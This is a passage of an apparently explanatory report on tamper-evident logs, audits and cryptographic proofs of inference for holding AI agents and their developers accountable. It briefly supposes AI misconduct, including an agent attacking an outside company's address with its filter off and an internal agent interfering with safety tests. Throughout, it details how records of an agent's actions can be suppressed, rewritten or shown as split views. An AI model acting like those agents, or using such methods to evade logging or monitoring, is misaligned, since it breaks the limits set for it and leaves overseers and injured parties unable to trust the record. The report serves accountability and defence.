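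Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events, editing, deleting and reordering entries at ten positions. The full system detected every change and raised no false alarms. A simple chain of hashes missed changes to the last entry, including its deletion, because no later entry depended on it. Only the version that posted fingerprints publicly could detect a second, rewritten history that was internally consistent. These results are convincing for entries that had reached the recorder.

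### The event that nobody logged

If the command at 14:20 never reaches the recorder, the next command still gets the number 48,213, its hash links correctly to entry 48,212, and every check passes. None of the three systems solves this problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal, and add that their log alone cannot reveal an event that somebody suppressed inside a batch. Beshane excludes requests that bypass the program. In Ojewale and colleagues' design, a successful check shows that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log", which is a much weaker claim than that every event was recorded.

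The simplest remedy is to issue a consecutive number before each action and block any action that lacks one. If somebody later removes entry 48,213, the gap in the numbering reveals the removal. Beshane's program works roughly like this in its slower modes, because it numbers and stores each decision before the software may act on it. The method fails if the agent has another route to the network, or if the developer runs a second copy with its own numbering. It also cannot detect entries removed from the end of the log, since a log cut off after entry 48,212 has no gap. If a custodian received the latest number every minute, the developer could remove only about a minute's worth of entries this way, provided it could not withhold the number.

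Users can also hold part of the evidence. If every reply comes with a signed receipt giving its sequence number, a customer can later demand the matching log entry, and the developer cannot plausibly deny that the entry existed. But most people will not keep receipts, and the developer need not issue one for an action it does not log. The injured company in the filter example never dealt with the agent's developer, so it has no receipt. The customer who gave the agent its task may have one, but may be reluctant to share it for fear of being sued.

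Reconciliation compares the log with a count made for another purpose. It can show that entries are missing, but not whether the filter was on. If the invoices for 10 June show 41 agent sessions and the log shows 40, one is missing. This works well for paid use, as long as the billing system does not get its numbers from the same gateway as the log. Measuring computing use also covers unpaid work, but much less precisely. If a data centre handles a million similar requests in a day and its meters are accurate to 1%, ten thousand requests could be missing from the log without the meters revealing it.

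A custodian could make random checks by using the agent through ordinary accounts and then requesting the records of those sessions. If the developer omits a fraction *p* of entries at random, the chance that *n* checks catch at least one omission is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% of entries missing, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching an omission. With one entry in a million missing, the chance is 0.03%. Random checks can therefore detect a habitual failure to log, but are nearly useless for detecting the removal of the single entry about the accident. They are more likely to detect the outage itself. One attempt per day to reach a forbidden address, at a random time, has a 25% chance of falling within a six-hour outage. With four independent attempts per day, the chance that at least one does is 68%. The developer must not be able to recognise the custodian's accounts, or it could treat them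 more carefully than other accounts.

The strongest remedy, where possible, is to have an outsider record the activity. A network provider, a hosting company or the damaged company itself can record a connection at 14:20 without relying on the developer's software. If the developer's log has no matching entry, the log is incomplete, as with the unlogged email in Zhao and colleagues' example. However, encryption usually hides the commands from a network provider, and a network address belonging to the developer does not identify the agent or model using it. The hosting company may also depend on the developer for business, and any of these outsiders may delete its records within weeks.

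Internal use can also do serious harm, but it is much harder to check because there may be no customer to keep a receipt and no invoice to compare. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the State of California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. When an internal agent reaches the outside world, the victim may have a record of the intrusion without having noticed it, as in Anthropic's July incidents. If the agent acts only inside the company, for example by interfering with safety tests, the only outside trace may be the computing time it used on rented machines. To get better evidence, a custodian would have to place its own recorder inside the developer's network or check the developer's recorder there. Bindschaedler and colleagues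 suggest, as future work, running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would make the gateway harder to bypass, but not impossible.

A developer therefore cannot credibly claim to have a record of everything its agent did. It can make a narrower claim, such as that the log contains every connection that left through one network gateway between 12:00 and 18:00, which others could check against the network provider's count.

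### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct logging duties, but they do not yet apply. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. A general coding agent is not obviously on the list, so the agent in the filter example would probably fall outside these duties unless somebody used it for a listed purpose.

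*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, or monitoring its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Developers of other high-risk systems have considerable freedom to decide which events are relevant.

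Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Other laws, particularly on personal data, can change that minimum. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same rule for deployers, the organisations that use the system. If these rules covered our agent, the developer could normally delete the log of 10 June after 10 December, and a company that took seven months to trace the damage might find the log already deleted.

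None of the three articles requires tamper-evident logging, a copy held by an outsider, or proof that the log is complete. A provider could apparently comply with an ordinary, editable log on its own servers, as long as it recorded the required events and kept them for the required time.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed all three articles but did not change their logging duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards are ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

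The amendments could also narrow the duties for some products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where equally protective product-safety laws can replace parts of the Act, and it may limit Articles 12 and 19, among other provisions. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, machinery has moved out of the Act's full high-risk regime, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements, including the duty to keep logs, to the machinery rules.

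For the systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can now order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess its compliance. This power may matter more for custody than any of the logging articles. An order could stop a company from deleting a log after six months, if the company recorded the incident and the office learns of it in time.

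## How a tamper-evident log works

Suppose the gateway did record the command at 14:20, and that the filter was off. The developer still holds the log, and by September it may have a good reason to change that entry. A hash deposited with an outsider beforehand would expose the change. A tamper-evident log gives the same protection to a record that is constantly growing.

### The hash chain

The simplest design is a hash chain. Number the records r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, start from a fixed value h₀, and compute for each record

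hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Each record's hash depends on that record and on every earlier one. If somebody changes record 48,213, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

The chain alone does not stop the log's owner from altering records. The developer can change record 48,213, recompute all the later values and present a chain that passes every check. An ordinary computer can recompute the values for a million short records in about a second.

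If a custodian received the chain's latest value at midnight on 10 June, the rewritten chain would have to reach that same value to go undetected. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that this is infeasible, and for two chains of equal length the argument is short. The chains share a final value but their records differ somewhere, so tracing both backwards must lead to a step where two different inputs produced the same hash. Nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256. Kao calls this property "non-equivocation", which overstates it, because a developer can still keep two histories with different final values and show them to different people.

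Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* addresses a different threat, an intruder who takes over the logging machine. In their scheme, each entry carries a code computed with a secret key. After every entry, the machine replaces the key with the key's hash and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives at 15:00 finds only the current key and cannot reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so they cannot forge a valid code for an entry made at 14:20. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property forward integrity. The intruder can still delete old entries, but a trusted machine that knows the first key will detect the deletion. The intruder can also write false entries with valid codes from 15:00 onwards.

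Forward integrity protects a developer against hackers and against employees who gain access later. It does little for the injured company, because a dishonest developer could keep a copy of the first key. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that nobody should trust the log's keeper at any point, which suits a liability dispute better. Outsiders must therefore keep testing the log.

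### How long the developer has to rewrite

A deposit protects only the records that came before it. If the custodian receives values at 14:00 and 15:00 and the agent runs its command at 14:20, the developer has 40 minutes to change the command's entry and recompute the end of the chain. The 15:00 deposit then fixes the false version, and no later check will reveal the change. With a deposit every minute, the developer has less than a minute. The window is never longer than the interval between deposits plus any delay the custodian tolerates, so the custodian should record every late deposit.

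The necessary interval between deposits depends on who might rewrite the log. People who cover up an incident usually learn of it after the fact. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. If the team learned of it only around then, even weekly deposits would have been frequent enough to expose any changes to the original logs. No interval is short enough to catch a program that falsifies entries as it writes them. Schneier and Kelsey describe the interval as a "knob" that the designer sets according to how often the logging machine is likely to be compromised. They had in mind machines that were often offline. A developer's gateway is always online and a deposit is only 32 bytes long, so there is little reason not to make one every minute.

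### A Merkle tree over eight records

Chains are awkward to use in a dispute. To show that record 48,213 belongs to the chain that produced the custodian's value, the developer has to hand over every later record too, including other customers' data. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one value, the root, is left.

With a toy rule, the reader can follow the arithmetic by hand. The rule combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits. It provides no security, because anyone can find other numbers that give the same answer, but the steps are the same as in a real log. Suppose eight records have the hashes in the first row, and record 6 is the entry for 14:20.

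| Level | Values from left to right |
|---|---|
| Hashes of records 1 to 8 | 12, 45, 08, 77, 31, 64, 29, 50 |
| Pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8) | 51, 63, 41, 37 |
| Halves (1–4, 5–8) | 94, 82 |
| Root | 56 |

The first pair, for example, gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, which leaves 51. The custodian holds only the root, 56.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a record is in the tree. The developer gives the injured company record 6 and three numbers, 31, 37 and 94, and says where each belongs. The company hashes the record, gets 64, and works upwards:

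- 3 × 31 + 7 × 64 = 541, which leaves 41
- 3 × 41 + 7 × 37 = 382, which leaves 82
- 3 × 94 + 7 × 82 = 856, which leaves 56

The result matches the custodian's root, and the company has seen no other record. If the developer had changed the entry to "filter on" and its hash had become 65, the same steps would have given 48, 03 and 03.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log only adds to an older one. Suppose the custodian had also received a root after the sixth record. The tree then combined 94 (records 1 to 4) with 41 (records 5 and 6), and 3 × 94 + 7 × 41 = 569, so the older root was 69. The developer now sends the custodian the numbers 94, 41 and 37, without the records themselves. Combining 94 and 41 gives 69, the older root. Combining 41 and 37 gives 82, and combining 94 and 82 gives 56, the newer root. The same 94 and 41 went into both roots, and together they cover records 1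 to 6, so those records have not changed. With a real hash function, a developer who had altered record 6 between the two deposits could not find numbers that pass both checks.

Real logs also add different prefixes when hashing records and when hashing pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a value from the middle of the tree as a record.

### A billion records a day

An inclusion proof grows by only one hash each time the log doubles in size. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, a proof in a log of a billion records needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. If each root covers the whole log so far and the developer keeps adding records for ten years, the proof grows to 42 hashes. Crosby and Wallach compared a hash chain with their tree on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event belonged to the log took about 800 megabytes with the chain and 3 kilobytes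 with the tree.

The custodian needs very little storage, since one root a minute comes to 46 kilobytes a day, or about 170 megabytes over ten years. Computing the tree also takes little time. Beshane built and signed one over 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple computer, and checking an inclusion proof took about 4 microseconds. If building time grows in proportion to the number of records, a billion records would take the same machine about 16 minutes. The developer has the larger burden because it has to keep the records themselves.

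In Crosby and Wallach's design, the log's keeper can delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. The hash of each deleted record stays in the tree, so proofs for the remaining records still work. A developer could use this design to delete users' conversations on schedule while keeping every entry about a safeguard.

### Dating a record

The gateway's clock showed 14:20:07, but the developer sets that clock. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) asked how anyone could trust the date on a file that can be changed without leaving physical traces. They first considered a "digital safety-deposit box", a service that keeps a dated copy of every document. The service could read everything, would need a lot of storage, and might lose or damage the copy. Sending only a hash solves most of these problems. The service adds the date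 and time to the hash, signs the result and returns it to the client as a certificate. It doesn't need to store anything.

The service could still agree to sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta addressed this by linking the certificates, so that each one includes data from the one before. To backdate a document to 10 June, the service would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other clients already hold. They found one remaining way to cheat, which was to prepare a chain of fake certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed combining the day's hashes into a tree and printing the root in newspaper advertisements. Libraries in many places would then keep the root on microfilm, where nobody could change it.

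A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time, but not that it was new then. Our developer could have written version 3 of its framework in January and had it stamped on 1 March. A record can be shown to be no older than a certain time only if it contains something nobody could have predicted before then. The custodian could send the gateway a fresh random value every minute, and the gateway could include the latest one in each entry. An entry that contains the value from 14:20 and appears under the root from 14:21 must have been made between those two times, whatever the gateway's clock showed. The developer also couldn't prepare entries in advance showing that the filter had passed its tests.

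### Split views and witnesses

The proofs above compare a record with a root, so they work only if everybody has the same root. Suppose the developer keeps two logs for 10 June, one showing the filter off and one showing it on, and signs a root for each. It gives one root to its insurer and the other to a regulator. Each can check proofs against its own root for years without noticing anything wrong. A custodian that publishes roots could do the same, perhaps because the developer pays it. Beshane acknowledges that the signer in his own system can show different histories to different recipients unless they compare roots or use an outside witness.

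If a log's keeper shows different versions of the log to different people, those people can detect it by comparing the signed roots they received. Two signed roots with different values for logs of the same length prove that something went wrong, and anyone can check them. Crosby and Wallach suggest that people who receive roots pass them on to several auditors, or that the keeper publish each root where everyone will see the same one.

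A *witness* routinely compares roots. It stores the last root it signed, requires a consistency proof for each new one, and countersigns only if the proof is valid. Readers then accept only roots with enough countersignatures. If three of five witnesses must sign, two conflicting roots could have only one signer in common, so one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. If four must sign, any two sets of signers share at least three witnesses, and all of those would have to be dishonest. However, two offline witnesses could then delay every new root.

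Haber and Stornetta proposed a similar scheme in which the document's hash picks the witnesses at random from a large pool. A cheat who wants only corrupt witnesses has to keep trying new hashes until one picks them. If half the pool were corrupt and each timestamp needed 40 signatures, this would take about a trillion attempts, and the successful hash would still have to belong to a plausible document.

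It helps if the witnesses have conflicting interests. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for factory robots in which the robot's manufacturer, the software provider, the factory's operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same root. After an accident they would be likely to blame one another, so they are less likely to agree secretly to change the record. The system's guarantees depend on the strong assumptions that nobody ever steals a signing key and that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel.

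### Certificate Transparency in practice

The best evidence about how such logs behave comes from the web. When a browser opens a secure site, it checks a certificate, a signed file confirming that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files, and a careless or dishonest one can let an impostor pose as somebody else's site. Certificate Transparency places certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees. The standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021), is meant to let anyone audit both the authorities and the logs. Cloudflare lists about 1.5 billion entries in one log, Yeti2024.

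When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed receipt, and the major browsers reject certificates that lack receipts from enough approved logs. Certificate authorities therefore have to log their certificates for browsers to accept them. AI developers face no such pressure, because an agent's command runs whether or not anybody logs it.

Certificate authorities had to stop issuing certificates based on SHA-1, an ageing hash function, by 1 January 2016. WoSign, a Chinese authority, kept issuing them after the deadline and dated them December 2015. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* (2016) found cryptographic proof of this for three certificates. They contained log receipts from after 1 January, so WoSign must have finished them after that date.

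For about 60 others, the maker of the Firefox browser had to argue from patterns. Certificates of this type were almost always dated on a Chinese working day, but 62 were dated on one Sunday, 20 December. In WoSign's own log, which numbered its entries in order, 64 certificates dated 20 December came after others dated 31 December. Much of this evidence came from records WoSign itself had submitted to public logs. Ristic (2017) remarks that without widespread public logging there is no way to verify the dates on a certificate.

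In a report of 16 September, WoSign (2016) admitted to eight wrongly issued certificates and blamed software bugs. It later admitted to backdating 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016). Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject new certificates from WoSign and from StartCom, an authority that WoSign had bought without disclosing it. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, whose auditors had missed problems that outsiders found using a public log. The Register (2016) quotes Mozilla's complaint that the auditors "failed to detect multiple issues they should have detected".

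Under the penalty, Firefox would reject WoSign certificates dated after 21 October 2016, but WoSign set those dates itself. Mozilla therefore warned that it would immediately and permanently stop trusting the company if it backdated any more certificates.

Ordinary web pages were less durable than the log. Tyro, an Australian payments company that held one of the suspect certificates, published a blog post on the matter. The post was gone within a day of being linked in the discussion that Markham (2016) had opened for Mozilla with *WoSign and StartCom*. A participant found a copy in Bing's cache and saved it to the Internet Archive.

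On 3 May 2020 DigiCert, an authority that also runs logs, discovered that an intruder had entered the system managing its CT2 log the previous evening. Rowley (2020) reported the break-in to the other participants the same day in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*. The intruder had exploited a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers, and could have requested the log's signing key. Rowley doubted that this had happened, because the intruder had made no attempt to hide and seemed to be using the servers for something else. But he had no proof either way, so he advised everyone to assume that the key had been compromised.

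Somebody with the key could sign false receipts for certificates that the log had never accepted, but they could not change the older part of the log undetected, because other people already held its roots. DigiCert identified the last root it trusted, from 5 p.m. on 2 May. Rowley gave the time zone as Mountain Standard Time, while DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) gave it as Mountain Daylight Time. These differ by an hour, so a custodian should record all times in UTC.

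Chrome permanently retired the log. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that Chrome cannot tell accidents from deliberate misconduct and so treats them alike. Existing certificates kept working because each also had a receipt from at least one other log. DigiCert discovered the break-in without the help of the Merkle tree and chose to report it. A custodian in the same position might be tempted not to.

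*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes an error found by Cert Spotter, a program Ayer runs to download and check logs. On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter computed a root from the first 65,569,149 entries of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log and got a different value from the one the log had published. Ayer traced the problem to a single entry. When he flipped one bit in its correct hash, the result matched the value in the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed that bit before DigiCert signed the root.

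DigiCert could not repair the log, because it would have had to find a certificate that matched the wrong hash, which is infeasible, or replace a root it had already signed and published. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) reports that Chrome's own monitoring had found the same error and that Chrome retired the log on 21 July. Web users noticed nothing, again because certificates carry receipts from several logs.

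A developer might blame a flipped bit for a record that does not match its root. Ayer's test would help check that claim. The record's hash will differ from the value in the tree in exactly one bit if a single flipped bit was to blame, but in about half of its 256 bits if somebody rewrote the record.

Most log failures have more ordinary causes. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which permanently ended the log. He attributes one to a security compromise, two to cosmic rays and most of the others to faulty software design or configuration. Transparency.dev, which hosts the talk, gives the main cause as innocent operational mistakes. In four of the fatal cases, the log signed inconsistent roots, which amounts to an accidental split view. One operator had reused a real log's key for a test log. In six others, the log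 issued a receipt for a certificate but never added the certificate.

Ayer recommends that a log return a receipt only after it has signed and stored a root that covers the entry. Beshane's recorder similarly waits for the disk before replying. A custodian should follow the same rule, since a receipt for a lost deposit could mislead a court. The custodian will also need backups. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2022) reports that further logs were retired after database failures that DigiCert could not repair. When a Let's Encrypt log lost rows in 2021, staff restored them from the original copy of the database (Porada, 2021, *2021-12-08 Oak CT Log Database Migration Post-mortem*). Such a repair is safe because anyone can check the restored rows against the published roots.

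### Anchoring to a public blockchain

Instead of buying a newspaper advertisement, the custodian can post its latest root on a public blockchain such as Ethereum. Thousands of computers hold copies of the chain, and changing an old entry would require control over much of the network. Everyone can see the same root with an approximate date, even if the custodian later goes out of business or becomes dishonest.

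The cost depends on how often the custodian posts. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, one posting costs about $6.89 on the main Ethereum chain and 0.23 cents on a low-cost network. Posting every minute would cost about $9,900 a day on Ethereum or $3.30 a day on the cheaper network. Posting once a day on Ethereum would cost about $2,500 a year. Kao notes that transaction fees are often unpredictable, so these figures could change considerably. The custodian can also reduce the cost by combining the roots of many developers' logs into one tree and posting a single value for all of them, much as Bayer and colleagues proposed for each day's documents.

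A developer could post two conflicting roots to a blockchain from two accounts and later point to the more convenient one. To prevent this, the developer would have to name its account in advance, ideally in the framework. For most purposes, deposits every minute with a custodian and a few witnesses, plus one blockchain posting a day, would probably be enough. The daily posting mainly guards against the custodian and the witnesses acting together.

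### Keeping the evidence good for ten years

A lawsuit about 10 June may still be running years later, when the log's hash function may no longer be secure. In 1992, Bayer and colleagues cited MD4 as a hash function that seemed reasonably secure. Within four years, a cryptographer had published two different inputs with the same MD4 hash. In 2017, researchers did the same for SHA-1, which Schneier and Kelsey had suggested for their logs.

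Signatures and hashes fail separately. The security of RSA, a common signature scheme, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Anyone who factors the number in a particular RSA key can forge signatures under that key, but this does not help them find a second file with a given SHA-256 hash. An attack on one signature scheme may not affect another. A large quantum computer would break RSA and the other signature schemes in common use today, while SHA-256 would keep most of its strength. If AI models speed up the discovery of new attacks, custodians will have less warning and should renew their evidence earlier.

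A log can survive the failure of its signature scheme fairly well, because the custodian and the witnesses can still compare the old roots in their archives, and a root printed in a newspaper never needed a signature. But a stranger can no longer check a signature without relying on somebody's archive.

The custodian preserves that ability through renewal, which means having the root and its signature timestamped together under a newer scheme before the old one fails. The new timestamp shows that the signature existed when only the key's owner could have made it. The custodian has to repeat this whenever a scheme begins to look weak, because a timestamp made after the scheme fails can't rule out forgery.

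Renewing a hash is harder, because the new timestamp has to cover the original document as well as the old certificate. The old certificate contains only the old hash. If only that certificate is stamped again, then once somebody can find a different document with the same hash, the renewed certificate fits both documents. Haber and Stornetta at first thought stamping the old certificate again was enough, but they corrected the mistake with Bayer a year later.

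It is much easier to create two new files with the same hash than to match the hash of an existing file. Records deposited before either attack was possible therefore remain fairly safe for a while after the easier one becomes possible. New deposits are no longer safe at that point, because a developer could prepare two frameworks with the same hash, deposit that hash, and later produce whichever version suited it.

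A custodian that holds only fingerprints cannot renew the hashes itself, because it does not have the records. The developer would have to hash every record again with a new function and deposit the new root while the old function was still secure. The custodian could then pick records at random and ask for inclusion proofs in both trees, to check that they cover the same log. The developer must therefore have kept all the records, and a billion entries a day at 512 bytes each, the entry size in Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, would take up almost two petabytes over ten years.

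It would be easier to build two trees from the first day, one with SHA-256 and one with an unrelated function such as SHA-3, and deposit both roots. The evidence would then remain reliable as long as either function was secure, and the custodian would store another 32 bytes per deposit.

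## Proving facts about records without disclosing them

The custodian's root shows that nobody has changed the entry for 14:20 since the deposit, but not that the model named in the entry produced the reply. To show that directly, the developer would have to hand over the customer's data and the model's weights, which are probably the developer's most valuable secret. A zero-knowledge proof, an attestation by secure hardware or a replay by a trusted checker may establish it with less disclosure.

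### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Suppose the developer wants to prove that output *y* came from the model with hash *h* on input *x*. Written out, the statement is that the developer knows weights *W* for which

H(*W*) = *h* and F(*W*, *x*, *s*) = *y*

*F* is the program that runs the model. The value *s* is a random seed, which the program needs because language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. The person checking the proof sees *h*, *x*, *s* and *y*, but not *W*.

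The developer, acting as the prover, runs the model, records the intermediate results and commits to them with a Merkle root. It then answers randomly chosen questions about those results. The verifier checks the answers, which takes much less work than producing the proof.

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying grids of numbers, and a random question can test a multiplication cheaply. Suppose the developer claims that the grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), times the grid with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), gives the grid with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3:

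- Multiplying the second grid by (1, 3) gives (23, 31), and multiplying the first grid by that gives (85, 193).
- Multiplying the claimed answer by (1, 3) also gives (85, 193), so the claim passes.

If the developer had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 196. For grids with a thousand rows and columns, the test takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the full calculation. Real systems use more elaborate tests and draw the random numbers from a very large range, so a false claim almost never passes.

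The developer must commit to its claim before it learns the random numbers used to test it, or it could choose an error that the tests would miss. In practice, it gets these numbers by hashing what it has already committed to, so it can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later. A zero-knowledge system also mixes random values into the answers so that they don't leak pieces of *W* but the tests still work.

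In principle, the statement can hide *x* and *y* as well. The developer would prove that it knows a request and a reply that match the sealed hashes in the log, and that the model produced that reply from that request. The injured company would learn that the named model produced the logged reply, but not what the reply was.

### Larger models and cheaper proofs

*Accountable Algorithms* proposed such proofs for decision rules in 2017. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZKAudit, a system that extends the idea to the training of modern neural networks. The developer first publishes cryptographic commitments to its training data and final weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. Anyone can then propose a function of the data and weights, such as a test for copyrighted images, and the developer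 publishes the result with a second proof.

Checking a ZKAudit proof took about 10 milliseconds. Proving a training step on a single image took between 47 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The cheapest audits cost $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. ZKAudit revealed the model's architecture and could not detect misleading examples planted in the training data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers language models of up to 13 billion parameters, but calculates its proving times by adding up the times from tests of individual operations.

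Proofs that a finished model produced a given output have advanced further. The times below come from different graphics processors, so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model and text | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters; 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per request, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |
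| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters; 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | No |

The zkLLM figures are measurements from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). FlashProve, a research prototype from Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators, proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the model FlashProve uses, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). That model may not be the largest put into provable form, since *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025)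 describes a version of the larger DeepSeek-V3.

These proofs still take far more computation than running the model. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much processor time as ordinary serving. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a factor of 41 to 50 and a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Few developers would pay that for every reply, but the cost would be trivial in a dispute about one command.

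Some systems save work by proving only a random sample of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied this approach layer by layer to a 70-billion-parameter model, though only in one run. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a spot check that takes the developer milliseconds, but each proof discloses some of the weights.

### What a valid proof leaves open

FlashProve and Sable prove calculations in whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point numbers, which computers round as they go. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. A developer that ran an ordinary service on 10 June therefore could not expect to produce an exact proof in September. It would have had to serve the provable version from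 the start. The loss of quality seems tolerable, since the two newest models that Solberg tested lost at most 1.6 percentage points on a standard knowledge test.

A buyer of such evidence should also ask how much of a reply the proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, though an optional mode checks every token against a looser standard. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, which is far too short for most coding agents, and it does not cover random sampling. Solberg points out that if somebody cut a reply short, it would still pass as complete. Sable covers every token, the random choices and the stopping point, but about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

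The checking software may also contain mistakes. FlashProve's designers proved the protocol's security in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But Help Net Security notes that the designers do not promise the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove facts about ordinary floating-point services, including random sampling, by testing random parts of the calculation. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. That may be enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but not for the filter example, where changing a few tokens could change the address that the agent attacked. Lowering this tolerance to 10% multiplies the resources needed for a proof by about 6.6, and a provider could still substitute a different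 address in a long reply.

Song also explains that the proof concerns a calculation the provider has, not the machine that performed it. A developer could produce a valid proof months later on another computer. The injured company still needs the log to show that the reply existed at 14:20 and that the agent acted on it.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation answers the question about the machine. It relies on a protected part of a computer, usually called an enclave, which keeps its memory encrypted so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe the procedure:

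1. **Measurement.** As the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and software that it loads.
2. **Signature.** A secure chip signs these hashes, together with any extra data from the software, using a key that cannot leave the chip.
3. **Check.** An outsider verifies the signature with the hardware vendor's public key and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

In a prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer sends an encrypted model into an enclave and an auditor sends encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed statement that links the model's hash, the tests' hash and the score. When a customer later sends a request, an enclave loads the model only if the model's hash matches the audited one, and returns a signed statement that covers the request and reply. The researchers suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use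 such statements in court after an accident to prove that the car's model had passed its audit.

The list of approved software needs protection too. A developer that controlled the list could approve a version without the filter for one afternoon and then delete the approval. Apple therefore publishes the approved software for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, in a public log. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features on users' messages, relies on a ledger that a third party keeps. Witnesses can protect either kind of list against split views, as with any other log.

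The prototype was slow because it used ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while a graphics processor without an enclave produced 202 tokens per second at 12 cents. The prototype was therefore about 48 times as expensive. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave itself slightly more than doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold on graphics processors with built-in enclaves.

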